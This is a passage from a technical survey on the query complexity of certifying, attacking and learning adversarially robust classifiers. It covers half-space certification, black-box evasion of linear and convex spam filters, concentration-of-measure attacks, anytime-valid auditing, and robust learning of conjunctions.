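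Theorem 23 of the same paper gives a general way to find witness sets. Fix an input $x$ and consider the part of the perturbation region that each classifier labels 1. Call a non-empty part minimal if no other classifier in the class has a smaller non-empty part inside it, and define minimal parts labelled 0 in the same way. The theorem states that if there are finitely many minimal parts of both kinds for every $x$, then there is a finite witness set.

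The witness set consists of $x$ and one point chosen from each minimal part. Suppose a classifier gives $x$ label 0 but has an adversarial point. The part labeled 1 is then nonempty, so it contains a minimal part and the point chosen from that part. Querying that point returns 1, which shows that $x$ is in the margin area. Conversely, any chosen point labeled 1 is itself adversarial. If $x$ has label 1, the same argument applies with the labels exchanged. The witness set has at most one point for each minimal part, plus $x$.

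The construction assumes that every non-empty part contains a minimal one. The theorem omits this condition, which can fail. In an appendix, Ashtiani and colleagues take the perturbation regions in continuous spaces to be open balls, which do not include their edges. If a half-plane overlaps an open disc, the half-plane's boundary can always be moved to make the overlap smaller but still non-empty, so there are no minimal parts. Since zero is finite, the theorem read literally would give a witness set that contains only $x$. That can't be right, because no finite number of queries certifies half-planes on a disc.

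When the disc is closed, the condition correctly excludes the example. A half-plane that includes its boundary line can touch the disc at any single point of the circumference, so each of those points is a minimal part.

Which side the boundary line belongs to also matters for the diamond. Ashtiani and colleagues state that its four corners give the minimal parts, which is correct if the class includes half-planes both with and without their boundary lines. If the line always belongs to the side labelled 1, the parts labelled 0 can shrink towards a corner indefinitely, so none of them is minimal. The four corners are still a witness set, because the convexity argument does not depend on minimal parts.

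These difficulties do not arise if some finite set of points in the region includes a member of every non-empty part labelled 1 and of every non-empty part labelled 0. Adding $x$ to such a set always gives a witness set. If the class contains the two constant classifiers, then a certifier that queries only inside the region also needs such a set, by the same argument as for finite regions, with parts in place of single points. For the same reason, choosing queries adaptively inside the region saves very few queries. After querying $x$, the certifier knows which label to look for, but it still has to check a point from every part that could have that label.

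### The effect of dimension

A half-space classifier in $d$ dimensions returns 1 on one side of a flat boundary. The convexity argument works for any region with finitely many corners. An $\ell_1$ ball has $2d$ corners, and an $\ell_\infty$ ball, which is a cube, has $2^d$. A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels, so certifying one input takes 1,568 queries for the $\ell_1$ ball and about $10^{236}$ for the cube. The boundary can cut off any one corner without changing the label anywhere else in the region, so a certifier that queries only points in the region must query every corner.

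For the $\ell_2$ ball, exact certification is still impossible, and tolerant certification now takes many queries. The argument that proved the polygon optimal in the plane also applies here. Each query in the larger ball can rule out only boundaries whose directions lie in a spherical cap, a round patch of the sphere, with angular radius at most $\arccos(1/(1+\gamma))$. The caps must cover the whole sphere, so the number of queries is at least the sphere's area divided by the area of the largest such cap.

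Gorodzha, Hoehner and Kur (2026), in *Approximating the Euclidean Ball by Polytopes*, use an earlier upper bound on the area of such caps. With $s = 1/(1+\gamma)$, it implies that the number of queries per input is at least

$$s\sqrt{2\pi(d-1)}\,\left(1-s^2\right)^{-(d-1)/2}.$$

For $d = 20$ and $\gamma = 0.1$ this is about 167 million, or 123 billion for all 738 inputs. Each extra dimension multiplies the number by about 2.4. The application to certification is a new calculation, not a published result, but the underlying geometry is well known. Gorodzha and colleagues recount that, in any fixed dimension $d$, a polytope needs on the order of $\eta^{-(d-1)/2}$ vertices to approximate the ball to within a distance $\eta$, and that this many are enough. In the plane, this is again of order $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$.

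This bound also holds for adaptive queries that stay inside the larger ball, and randomization barely lowers it. If the direction of the boundary is random, the counting argument for finite regions applies with caps in place of points, and a certifier with 5% error rates still needs about 158 million queries.

Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2019), in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, proved a similar bound for learning. Their learner has to find a half-space with error at most $\epsilon$ on points spread uniformly over the unit ball, and it may query any point in the ball but none outside. It needs at least on the order of

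$$(1/\epsilon)^{(d-1)/(d+1)}$$

queries in any fixed dimension, which in high dimensions is almost as many as the $1/\epsilon$ or so random examples that a learner without queries would need. The difficulty is the same in both problems. A small cap can contain all the points with label 1, and there are many places to hide it. If the learner can also ask which of two points has the higher score, the number falls to about $d\log(1/\epsilon)$.

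A certifier could accept a much larger tolerance to save queries, but in high dimensions this does not go far. A simpler cap bound that Gorodzha and colleagues take from work by Keith Ball implies that $N$ queries can separate two radii only if their ratio is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{2\ln N}}.$$

With a million queries per input and 784 dimensions, the outer radius must be at least 5.3 times the inner one. The random polytopes of Gorodzha and colleagues come close to this trade-off for large $d$. Their number of vertices grows like $e^{c\sqrt{d}}$ for some constant $c$. They contain a ball of constant radius, and their vertices are at a distance of order $d^{1/4}$.

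The same exponential growth appears in guarantees for learning with tolerance, where the learner's robust loss for the actual perturbation region has to be nearly as low as the best loss in the class for a larger region. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2022) trains on randomly perturbed examples and then smooths the resulting classifier. Its guarantee requires $(1+1/\gamma)^{\zeta d}$ times as many examples as ordinary learning, where $\zeta$ is a constant and $d$ measures the dimension of the space. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) continues this work in the same setting.

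### Queries far from the input

The 167 million queries are necessary only if the certifier stays inside the larger ball. If it can query any point, it can find the distance to a half-space boundary with a few binary searches. The method below for doing this in certification is a simple one derived here, not taken from a published source.

Suppose the input is at the origin and the classifier gives it label 0. A boundary that misses the origin has the form $u \cdot z = 1$, with label 1 where $u \cdot z \ge 1$. Its distance from the origin is $1/\|u\|$, so the certifier needs to estimate the length of $u$. For positive $t$, the point at position $t$ on the $i$-th coordinate axis gets label 1 exactly when $u_i \ge 1/t$. A query at $t = 5$ therefore tests whether $u_i$ is at least 0.2, and a query at $t = 50$ tests whether it is at least 0.02. For negative $t$, the condition is $u_i \le 1/t$.

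For $d = 20$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the certifier can proceed as follows:

1. Query the input itself. If the label is wrong, the robust loss is 1 and no more queries are needed.
2. For each of the 20 coordinates, divide the interval from $-1$ to $1$ into 99 equal cells and find the cell that contains $u_i$ by binary search. Treat the values beyond each end as one more cell. If $u_i$ is in either of these, the boundary meets that axis within distance 1, so the input is not robust.
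3. Replace each $u_i$ by the midpoint of its cell and calculate the length of the resulting vector. Count the input as non-robust if the length is at least $21/22$.

Each coordinate has 101 cells, so each search takes at most 7 queries, and the total is at most $1 + 20 \times 7 = 141$. Each midpoint is off by at most $1/99$, so the estimate of $\|u\|$ is off by at most $\sqrt{20}/99 \approx 0.0452$. Boundaries that reach the inner ball have $\|u\| \ge 1$, and those that miss the outer ball have $\|u\| < 1/1.1 \approx 0.909$. The threshold $21/22$ is halfway between these values, about 0.0455 from each, so the error is too small to make the answer wrong.

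In general, the method takes on the order of $d\log(d/\gamma)$ queries. With 784 dimensions and the same tolerance, it takes at most 7,841 queries. For the cube, the procedure uses the sum of the absolute values $|u_i|$ instead of the length, and it needs finer cells. In 20 dimensions it then takes at most 181 queries, while the cube has 1,048,576 corners.

In the plane, the polygon is better for large tolerances and binary search for small ones:

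| Tolerance $\gamma$ | Polygon vertices | Binary search, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 19 |
| 0.001 | 71 | 25 |
| 0.000001 | 2,222 | 45 |

The dual-plane argument also gives a lower bound for certifiers that may query anywhere. Each query removes at most half of the remaining circle, and the opponent can still defeat the certifier as long as the chord of the remaining arc comes closer than $1/(1+\gamma)$ to the center. For $\gamma = 0.001$, a deterministic certifier therefore needs at least 7 queries. Both this minimum and the number of queries that binary search uses grow in proportion to $\log(1/\gamma)$.

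Learning theorists have studied how many queries it takes to find the half-space itself. *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (2016) finds a boundary through the origin to accuracy $\epsilon$ with on the order of $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ queries at freely chosen points. According to Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025), in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, every learner needs at least this order of queries, because describing a half-space to that accuracy takes about $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ bits and each query returns one bit. This limit does not directly apply to a certifier, which needs only the distance to the boundary, not its direction.

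Freely chosen queries can also help with exact certification of the cube. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that an algorithm by Hopkins and others can infer the labels of any $n$ given points with on the order of $d\log^2 d\,\log n$ queries, if it may query points outside the given set. If the given points are the $2^d$ corners of a cube, this should allow exact certification with roughly $d^2$ queries per input, up to logarithmic factors. The certifier still needs the label of every corner, but it can infer most of them without querying them.

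The boundary is the same for all 738 inputs, so a certifier could further reduce the number of queries per input by locating the boundary once and calculating its distance to every input. However, small errors in the boundary's direction matter more for inputs further away, so the number of queries would depend on how widely the inputs are spread, which the definition of certification does not allow. Searching separately around each input avoids this problem and takes at most 104,058 queries for $d = 20$ and $\gamma = 0.1$.

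### What distant queries assume

In the 20-dimensional example, some queries are up to 99 times the perturbation radius away from the input. For an image, this could require pixel values outside the valid range, which the software around the classifier may reject or clip.

Diakonikolas and colleagues describe a related weakness in learning half-spaces on normally distributed data, where the rarer label has probability $p$. A learner that can only query points from its sample needs about $d/p$ queries, up to logarithmic factors, unless the sample is exponentially large in $d$. A learner that can query any point could find the rarer label quickly by querying extremely far from the data. But even a tiny amount of noise can make those answers useless, because so little of the data lies there that all the labels could be wrong. Their algorithm tolerates noise and uses about $1/p$ queries to find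 the rarer label, or $1/\epsilon$ if that is smaller, plus a number proportional to $d$.

A learner that starts with a few examples of the rarer label no longer needs the first part. A certifier may be in this position, because its sample often contains inputs that the classifier labels differently. The boundary must cross the straight line between two such inputs, and a binary search along that line finds the crossing without leaving the range of the data. The certifier could then explore the boundary nearby. This is more practical than querying at 99 radii, but it doesn't provide a guarantee for every distribution, because all the sampled inputs may have the same label.

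Using any query outside the perturbation region also requires assuming that the classifier is a half-space there. Suppose a classifier in 20 dimensions has a flat boundary at distance 1/2 from the input, equally inclined to every axis, but returns 0 everywhere outside the larger ball. The boundary would meet the axes at distance 2.24, which is outside that ball, so every query in the binary searches would return 0 and the certifier would declare the input robust. Queries that cover the larger ball would reveal the boundary, but being sure of finding every boundary of this kind would take at least 167 million of them.

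## Is the attacker's query problem easier than the certifier's?

A black-box attacker and a certifier both query labels, but the attacker has less to prove. If $x$ and some point in its perturbation region get different labels, those two labels prove that $x$ is vulnerable, without any assumption about the classifier. A proof of robustness has to cover the whole region. If nothing is known about the classifier, that means querying every point, which takes 166,751 queries for 100-bit inputs with up to three flipped bits. For a diamond-shaped region in the plane, the labels of the four corners are enough, but only if the decision boundary is a straight line.

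One adversarial point is enough to prove that a classifier isn't robust, but finding it can take many queries. If the 100-bit region contains only one, an attacker who tries points in random order needs about 83,000 queries on average. If adversarial points make up 1% of the region, only 299 random queries are needed to find one with 95% probability. The number of queries an attacker needs therefore depends on how vulnerable the particular classifier is, while the certifier has to plan for the hardest case in the class.

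### A perfect attacker is also a certifier

Ashtiani and colleagues define an adversary as an algorithm that receives a set $S$ of inputs and query access to a classifier, and returns a set of points. The output is an admissible attack if every returned point is adversarial for some input in $S$, and every input in $S$ that has an adversarial point gets at least one. They then define four properties:

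- A perfect adversary returns an admissible attack for every set of inputs and every classifier in the class.
- A proper adversary queries only points inside the perturbation regions of its inputs.
- An efficient adversary uses a number of queries that grows linearly with the number of inputs.
- A non-adaptive adversary chooses all its queries from the inputs alone, before it reads any label.

They observe that a perfect, non-adaptive adversary with query bound $f(n)$ yields witness sets of size $f(n)$. Given a single input $x$, the adversary queries a fixed set of at most $f(1)$ points, and their labels determine its output. Because the adversary is perfect, the output is empty exactly when $x$ has no adversarial point. The labels therefore determine whether $x$ is in the margin area, as the definition of a witness set requires.

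A perfect adversary that adapts its queries doesn't directly give the certifier a fixed set of queries, but the certifier can still use it to certify robustness. The certifier runs the adversary on each sampled input and counts the input as vulnerable if the adversary returns a point. No finite query budget is enough to certify half-planes on a disc, so no perfect adversary with a fixed query limit exists for them either.

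Adaptivity makes little difference for proper adversaries. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) point out in *Computational Concentration of Measure* that an attacker who queries only inside the region can stop at the first success. The attacker can therefore plan as if every query will fail, which fixes the list of queries in advance. For a perfect, proper adversary, with one list for each possible label of $x$, this argument gives a witness set of at most $2f(1)+1$ points, even if the adversary is adaptive.

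Perfect attack is at least as hard as exact certification, and sometimes far harder, because the attacker must also find the adversarial point. Suppose every classifier in a class labels the 100-bit region 0 except for at most one adversarial point, and a known point $b$ outside the region has label 1 exactly when that adversarial point exists. A certifier then needs to query only $b$, while a perfect attacker may need 166,750 queries.

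Real attackers are not perfect. A spammer whose message is blocked can try a different one, and a thief needs only one forged document to pass. Any point such an attacker returns is still adversarial, but the attacker may return nothing even when an adversarial point exists. An empty output therefore doesn't show that the input is robust, so the argument that turns an adversary into a certifier no longer works.

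### Near-cheapest evasion of linear filters

Some attackers want more than any adversarial point. A spammer would like to change a message as little as possible, since every change makes it a worse advertisement. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, model this with a cost for each feature, so that changing $x$ to $z$ costs

$$a(z) = \sum_i a_i\,|z_i - x_i|.$$

The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and looks for a passing message whose cost is within a given factor of the minimum.

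An attacker who can always find an adversarial point within $1+\gamma$ times the minimum distance from the input could also do a tolerant certifier's job. If the point found is farther than $(1+\gamma)r$ from the input, then no adversarial point lies within $r$, so the input is robust at radius $r$. Otherwise, the attacker has found an adversarial point within $(1+\gamma)r$. Near-optimal attacks are therefore subject to the same kind of query lower bounds as tolerant certification.

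For linear filters with continuous features, Lowd and Meek's attack works as follows:

1. Change the features of the blocked message one at a time to those of the passing message until the label flips. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. This takes at most $n$ queries for $n$ features.
2. Use binary search on that feature to find a point very close to the boundary.
3. From there, change each other feature until the label flips. The smaller the change needed, the larger the feature's weight.
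4. Return to the original message and change only the feature with the highest weight per unit of cost, until the message passes.

Changing one feature is enough because the boundary is flat and the attacker minimizes a weighted sum of the changes to each feature. The passing point with the smallest sum is a corner of a stretched diamond, as in the certification of half-planes. The attack gets within any chosen factor $1+\epsilon$ of this minimum, with a query count of roughly $n$ times the number of binary search steps per feature.

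Features that are either present or absent are harder to handle. Lowd and Meek prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given feature of a linear filter can ever affect the label, but an attacker doesn't need to know this. If every change costs the same, the attacker can start from the passing message and repeatedly undo a change, or replace two changes with a single new one, as long as the message still passes. When no such step works, the cost is at most twice the minimum. Otherwise, some passing message would need fewer than half as many changes, and its most useful change would outweigh the two least useful current ones, so a replacement would still be possible. If the search ends with nine changes, the attacker therefore also knows that no four changes would work.

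They tested an optimized version of this attack on two linear filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The attacker saw only whether the filter blocked a message, and could add or disguise words from a limited list.

| Word list | Filter | Median changes | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
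| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The attack's cost never exceeded 1.5 times the minimum, but this figure leaves out the runs that failed at the start. In 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs, the attacker could not find a first feature that flipped the label. Lowd and Meek reasonably suggest that a spammer would start again with a different pair of messages. A certifier couldn't do that, because replacing the difficult inputs would bias the estimate of the robust loss.

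### Classifiers with one convex side

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extends the problem to boundaries that need not be flat. It requires only that one side of the boundary be convex, either the set of points the filter blocks or the set it lets through. An anomaly detector that accepts everything inside a sphere meets this condition. The attacker can query any point in $D$-dimensional space and again starts with one blocked input and one passing input.

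If the set of blocked inputs is convex and the attacker's cost is an $\ell_1$ distance, the corner test from half-plane certification still works. Its $2D$ queries show either that the filter blocks a whole ball around the input or that it lets one of the corners through. Binary search on the size of the ball then narrows down the minimum cost. With 784 features, an attacker who knows the minimum to within a factor of 100 can get within 10% of it in six rounds, or at most 9,408 queries. The search finds an evading point and proves that no other has a much lower cost, so the same queries work for both attacking and certifying.

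Nelson and colleagues reduce this to the order of $L + \sqrt{L}\,D$ queries, where $L$ is the number of binary search steps. They also prove that every method needs at least the larger of $D$ and $L$ queries in the worst case.

The corner test does not work if the passing side is the convex one, because the ball can meet a convex set even when none of the ball's corners lie in it. In this case, the attacker collects samples by taking a random walk through the passing side from the known passing point. If no sample falls inside the ball, the attacker cuts away the part of the passing side that the samples show to be too far from the ball's center. The attacker repeats this until a sample falls inside the ball, or until so little is left that the ball and the passing side very probably don't meet. The method takes on the order of $D^5$ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, and assumes that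 the passing side contains a ball of some minimum size. For 784 features, $D^5$ is about 300 trillion, so the attack is hardly practical even though its query count is polynomial.

The attacker's search depends on already knowing a passing point. Without one, no fixed number of queries is enough to find a convex region in the plane, because the region could be an arbitrarily small disc. A certifier could run the same search if its sample happened to contain a passing input, but it can't count on having one. Much of the attacker's advantage in this setting comes from this extra information rather than from an easier goal.

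With straight-line ($\ell_2$) costs and a convex blocked side, near-cheapest evasion becomes intractable. Suppose the filter blocks every point the attacker queries inside a ball and lets through every point outside it. The blocked side could be the whole ball or only the convex hull of the queried points. To know that the cheapest evading point is close to the surface of the ball, the attacker has to query enough points for the hull to contain a ball that is only slightly smaller, as in tolerant certification. Nelson and colleagues show that getting within a factor $1+\epsilon$ of the minimum takes at least

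$$\left(\frac{(1+\epsilon)^2}{(1+\epsilon)^2-1}\right)^{(D-2)/2}$$

queries. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is about 7 million in 20 dimensions and more than $10^{297}$ in 784. For half-spaces in 20 dimensions, binary search needs at most 141 queries for the same tolerance. Queries far from the input help with a half-space, because they reveal the tilt of its one flat boundary. They reveal nothing about dents in a ball.

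An attacker who doesn't need the smallest possible change can avoid the problem by searching only along the $2D$ axis directions. This finds an evading point within a factor of about $\sqrt{D}$ of the minimum distance, or 28 for 784 features. If the classifier is fragile enough, a change 28 times the minimum may still be too small to notice.

### Attacks that rely on the input distribution

Another family of attacks requires the coordinates of the input to be independent but assumes nothing about the boundary. In high dimensions, almost every input is then within a small Hamming distance of any given set that is not too improbable, a fact known as concentration of measure. If a classifier errs on 1% of inputs, almost all the others are close to an error. This shows that adversarial points exist, but not how to find them.

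Mahloujifar and Mahmoody gave a polynomial-time method for finding them in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018). It works only if the target set has probability well above $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of coordinates. Etesami and colleagues remove this limit. For a target set of probability at least $\epsilon$, their attack succeeds on a random input with probability at least $1-\delta$ and changes on the order of

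$$\sqrt{n \ln\left(1/(\epsilon\delta)\right)}$$

coordinates. They bound its running time, and so its number of queries, by a polynomial in $n/(\epsilon\delta)$, without giving an explicit count.

The attack goes through the coordinates in order. At each one, it estimates the probability of ending up in the target set if the remaining coordinates were random. It changes the coordinate if the best available value would multiply this probability by at least $e^\lambda$, or if the current value would divide it by at least $e^\lambda$. In an idealized version with exact probabilities, the attack always reaches the target, and the expected number of changes $T$ satisfies

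$$\lambda T - \frac{n\lambda^2}{2} \le \ln(1/\epsilon).$$

The best choice of $\lambda$ gives $T \le \sqrt{2n\ln(1/\epsilon)}$. With a 1% target set, the bound is about 303 changes out of 10,000 coordinates, but about 30 out of 100. The attack is therefore guaranteed to change only a small share of the input when there are very many coordinates. Pixels in a photograph are also far from independent, and Etesami and colleagues say their results don't rule out robust classifiers for images or speech.

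If the target set is the classifier's error region, the attacker must know the correct label of every altered input, as in exact-in-the-ball robustness. With label queries alone, the attacker can instead target the set of inputs that the classifier labels 1. If this set is not too improbable, almost every input labeled 0 is close to an input labeled 1, and the attack finds one.

Etesami and colleagues also prove that an efficient attack of this generality has to query points outside the perturbation region. For example, suppose a classifier takes 10,000 random bits and returns 1 when fewer than half of them are 1s. To change the label of an input with 5,050 ones, an attacker has to flip 51 of them to 0. If the attacker flips 51 bits at random, the chance that they are all 1s is less than one in $10^{15}$. An attacker who knows how each bit affects the label can choose the right ones immediately,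 but in the proof these effects are random and unknown. Queries inside the region almost always return the same label, so the attacker learns almost nothing about the effects from them. Near the boundary, which may be far from this input, flipping a single bit can change the label and show how that bit affects it.

### Classifiers that take many queries to attack

A classifier could be safe in practice if finding its adversarial points took too many queries, so lower bounds on attacks might offer a defence. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) studies how many queries an attacker needs when the attack doesn't have to be perfect. The attacker knows the input distribution, the correct labels and the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing power, but doesn't know the training sample. After at most $q$ queries, the attacker must commit to a perturbation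 function $p$, which moves every input by at most a fixed distance. The attack succeeds if $p$ causes at least half as many errors as the best possible perturbation function would. The query complexity is the smallest $q$ for which some attacker succeeds with probability at least 99% over the random training sample.

Their general lower bound comes from counting. After $q$ yes-or-no answers, a deterministic attacker can have arrived at no more than $2^q$ different perturbation functions. Suppose that no single function works against more than a fraction $s$ of the classifiers that training might have produced. Then $2^q$ functions work against at most a fraction $2^q s$, so an attacker who fails with probability at most $\kappa$ needs

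$$q \ge \log_2\frac{1-\kappa}{s}.$$

A learning algorithm whose decision boundaries vary greatly from one training sample to the next has a small $s$. Głuch and Urbanke describe such boundaries as having high entropy. The query bound grows only logarithmically as $s$ shrinks, so $s$ must be extremely small to provide much security. Even if no function works against more than one classifier in a million, the bound for 99% success is only 20 queries.

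The bound has been applied to two synthetic tasks. In the first, the two classes are parallel line segments of length $m$ in the plane, and a nearest-neighbour classifier gives each point the label of the closest of $2m$ training examples. Its errors depend on where the examples fall along the segments, so an attacker who learns about one stretch learns little about the others. An attacker who must come close to the maximum possible damage, not just half of it, needs on the order of $m$ queries. If the classifier were linear, two binary searches could locate its boundary, however large $m$ is.

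In the second task, the classes are concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier is a quadratic neural network, whose boundary is an ellipsoid. Głuch and Urbanke prove a lower bound of order $d$ queries, again for near-maximal attacks, in a simplified model where the errors form a single randomly rotated cap. They conjecture that the real network is no easier to attack, and suspect that about $d^2$ queries would be enough, since it takes about that many numbers to describe an ellipsoid.

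Another of their theorems gives a lower bound that grows as ordinary error falls. They cite an earlier experiment in which a quadratic network in 500 dimensions had an estimated error of $10^{-20}$, yet perturbations of length 0.18 could make it fail on about half of all inputs. Even with a generous value of 1 for an unknown constant in the theorem, the guaranteed minimum for this network is 64 queries, which would hardly slow down an attacker.

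One general defence injects randomness into an existing classifier and at most doubles its ordinary error. The number of queries that an attacker is guaranteed to need falls quickly as the permitted perturbation grows. Ignoring constants, a guarantee of 100 queries in 784 dimensions covers perturbations of up to about 1/2,800 of the distance between the classes.

A classifier that takes many queries to attack is not necessarily robust. The quadratic network's robust loss at perturbation length 0.18 is about 1/2, and a certifier would have to report that loss however many queries an attack takes. The query-complexity guarantee is also an average over training samples. If the training sample leaks, or someone publishes a successful perturbation function for the trained classifier, later attackers need no queries.

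The definition also leaves out attackers who keep querying while they attack a particular input. The labels near one input of the nearest-neighbour classifier usually depend on only a few training examples, so the number of queries it takes to attack that input need not grow with $m$, even though attacking the whole distribution at once takes on the order of $m$ queries.

### What a failed attack is worth

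Successful attacks give a lower bound on the robust loss. If an attack succeeds on 30% of 738 random inputs, the robust loss is at least 25% with 95% confidence. We can't tell how many of the other 70% are robust without knowing how often the attack misses adversarial points.

Suppose half of all inputs are vulnerable and the attack finds an adversarial point for 90% of those. After a failed attack, the probability that the input is vulnerable drops from 50% to about 9%. If the attack finds only 30% of them, the probability drops only to about 41%, so the failure is weak evidence of robustness. Measuring this success rate requires knowing which inputs are vulnerable, which is what certification is supposed to establish. Testing the attack on other classifiers whose vulnerable inputs are known helps only if those classifiers are vulnerable in similar ways.

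The theoretical attacks differ greatly in what we can conclude when they fail. If Nelson and colleagues' corner test finds no evading point, the ball certainly contains none, provided that the blocked side is convex. A failure of Etesami and colleagues' attack on the error region is evidence that the region has probability below $\epsilon$. This concerns ordinary error, which a certifier can check with far fewer queries.

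Testers also tend to choose each attack after seeing how the last one went, and to stop when they like the result, which invalidates ordinary significance tests. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, offer a way to handle this. Their auditor looks for a subgroup of inputs on which an AI system's average score is below a threshold $g$, and considers only subgroups that make up at least a minimum share of all inputs. The auditor tests two opposed hypotheses:

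- The model's hypothesis is that every such subgroup scores at least $g$. Rejecting it shows that the system has a failure.
- The auditor's hypothesis is that, within a budget of $m$ observations, the auditor's strategy will settle on failing subgroups. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this audit.

The tests work like bets. Suppose the threshold is 90% correct answers and the auditor bets that a subgroup scores only 60%. The auditor starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by $0.4/0.1 = 4$ after each wrong answer and by $0.6/0.9 = 2/3$ after each right one, and rejects the hypothesis that every subgroup scores at least 90% when the stake reaches 20. Three wrong answers in a row at the start are enough. If the hypothesis is true, the stake does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This holds however the auditor chooses the subgroups and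 whenever the auditor stops.

For the auditor's hypothesis, the bets go in the opposite direction and start only after $m$ observations. Zhou and colleagues prove that this wait is necessary, because before then any valid test's chance of correctly passing a system is at most its permitted error rate. The two hypotheses can't both be true, so running both tests keeps the overall error rate at 5%.

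Both can be false, however, if the system fails on a subgroup that the auditor never settles on. The system then passes the audit, correctly by the terms of the test, although it is not robust. In their experiments with science questions, they made a system worse at chemistry, and auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed it. An auditor who already knew where the failure was could detect it with as few as 15 to 25 observations.

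A pass supports a claim of overall robustness only if the auditor's strategy is consistent, meaning it eventually concentrates on failing subgroups whenever any exist. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two hypotheses then become exact opposites as the budget goes to infinity. For subgroups of at least a minimum size, random sampling with a suitable learning method can be consistent.

The framework does not cover single adversarial points because they have no minimum size. A tester could still use the framework by scoring each input by whether a particular attack fails on it. The audit would then test whether that attack has a low success rate in every large subgroup, but it would not test better attacks. Searching for adversarial points would require a strategy that eventually finds one whenever one exists, and no sequence of queries can guarantee that for the single-point classifiers in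 the plane.

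## Can a defender learn a robust classifier by asking for labels near the data?

A certifier or an attacker queries a finished classifier, but a defender who is still building one can ask an expert for the correct labels of altered inputs. This section uses the exact-in-the-ball definition of robustness, which requires the learner's hypothesis $h$ to agree with the true labelling function $c$ throughout the perturbation region. This is difficult because a hypothesis can be right on almost all random inputs and still be wrong close to many of them.

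The main example is the class of conjunctions on $n$ bits. A conjunction is a list of requirements, called literals, such as "bit 3 is 1" or "bit 7 is 0", and it gives label 1 to the strings that meet all of them. In a monotone conjunction, every literal requires a bit to be 1.

### What random examples alone can achieve

Without queries, the learner sees only random inputs with their correct labels. Gourdeau and colleagues proved in 2019 that this is not enough to learn a robust classifier if the guarantee has to hold for every distribution, even when the attacker can flip only one bit. Suppose the correct label is either the first bit or the second, and the two bits are equal in every input that occurs. The learner can't tell from any sample which of the two rules is correct, and the choice doesn't affect ordinary error. But flipping the first bit produces a string on which the rules disagree,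 so any classifier mislabels that string under one of them. Averaged over the two rules, the robust loss is at least 1/2. A similar argument rules out efficient learning for every class except the trivial ones, which contain a single function or two functions that differ on every input.

Label queries near the data have more room to help when the distribution is well behaved. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random strings of 1,000 bits, the attacker can flip up to 40 bits, and the true label is a conjunction of 80 literals. The hypothesis that always returns 0 has an ordinary error of $2^{-80}$, so no sample of realistic size will contradict it. Yet its robust loss is about 54%, because that share of inputs satisfies at least 40 of the 80 literals, and the attacker can flip bits to satisfy the rest.

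Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) turned this effect into a lower bound in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks*. Learning monotone conjunctions under the uniform distribution, against an attacker who can flip $\rho$ bits, takes a number of examples that grows at least like $2^\rho$. When $\rho$ is about $\log_2 n$, this lower bound is only about $n$, and a polynomial number of examples is enough. The attacker can rarely satisfy a conjunction with at least $\max(4\rho, 16\ln(1/\epsilon))$ literals, so the learner can ignore conjunctions that long. A conjunction of $4\rho$ literals is true with probability $2^{-4\rho}$, which is $n^{-4}$ when $\rho = \log_2 n$, so a sample of polynomial size will contain positive examples of the shorter ones.

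Gourdeau and colleagues define the robustness threshold of a class as the largest number of bit flips an adversary can make while a polynomial number of examples is still enough to learn a robust classifier. A polynomial number is no longer enough if the adversary's budget grows faster than this threshold. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* collects the known thresholds for learning from random examples. Most hold for log-Lipschitz distributions, in which flipping one bit changes the probability of a string by at most a constant factor.

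| Class | Distribution | Robustness threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Any non-trivial class | Arbitrary | 0 |
| Monotone conjunctions | Log-Lipschitz | Order $\log n$ |
| Decision lists | Log-Lipschitz | Order $\log n$ |
| Parities | Log-Lipschitz | $n$ |
| Majorities | Uniform | $n$ |
| Half-spaces on bits | Log-Lipschitz | At most order $\log n$, exact value open |

A decision list is a chain of if-then rules, each with a condition of at most $k$ literals. A parity returns 1 when an odd number of chosen bits are 1, and a majority returns 1 when most of the chosen bits are 1. The limit does not apply to parities and majorities because a learner with small ordinary error on them must be exactly right. For example, two different parities disagree on at least half of uniformly random strings.

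These polynomial bounds can have very large exponents. For general decision lists with $k = 3$ under the uniform distribution, the explicit constants in the thesis put the exponent of $1/\epsilon$ above 134 million. The results show where the number of examples starts to grow very rapidly, but the proofs do not provide usable sample sizes.

### Labels of nearby points

In 1992 Baum and Lang found that when a learning algorithm chose its own queries about handwritten characters, the images often looked meaningless to the people who had to label them. Partly for this reason, Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade proposed local membership queries in 2013. The learner may ask for the label $c(z)$ only if $z$ lies within some distance $\lambda$ of a training example. Such queries are useful for ordinary learning. For example, queries that change on the order of $\log n$ bits make it possible to learn decision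 trees of polynomial size when the bits are independent.

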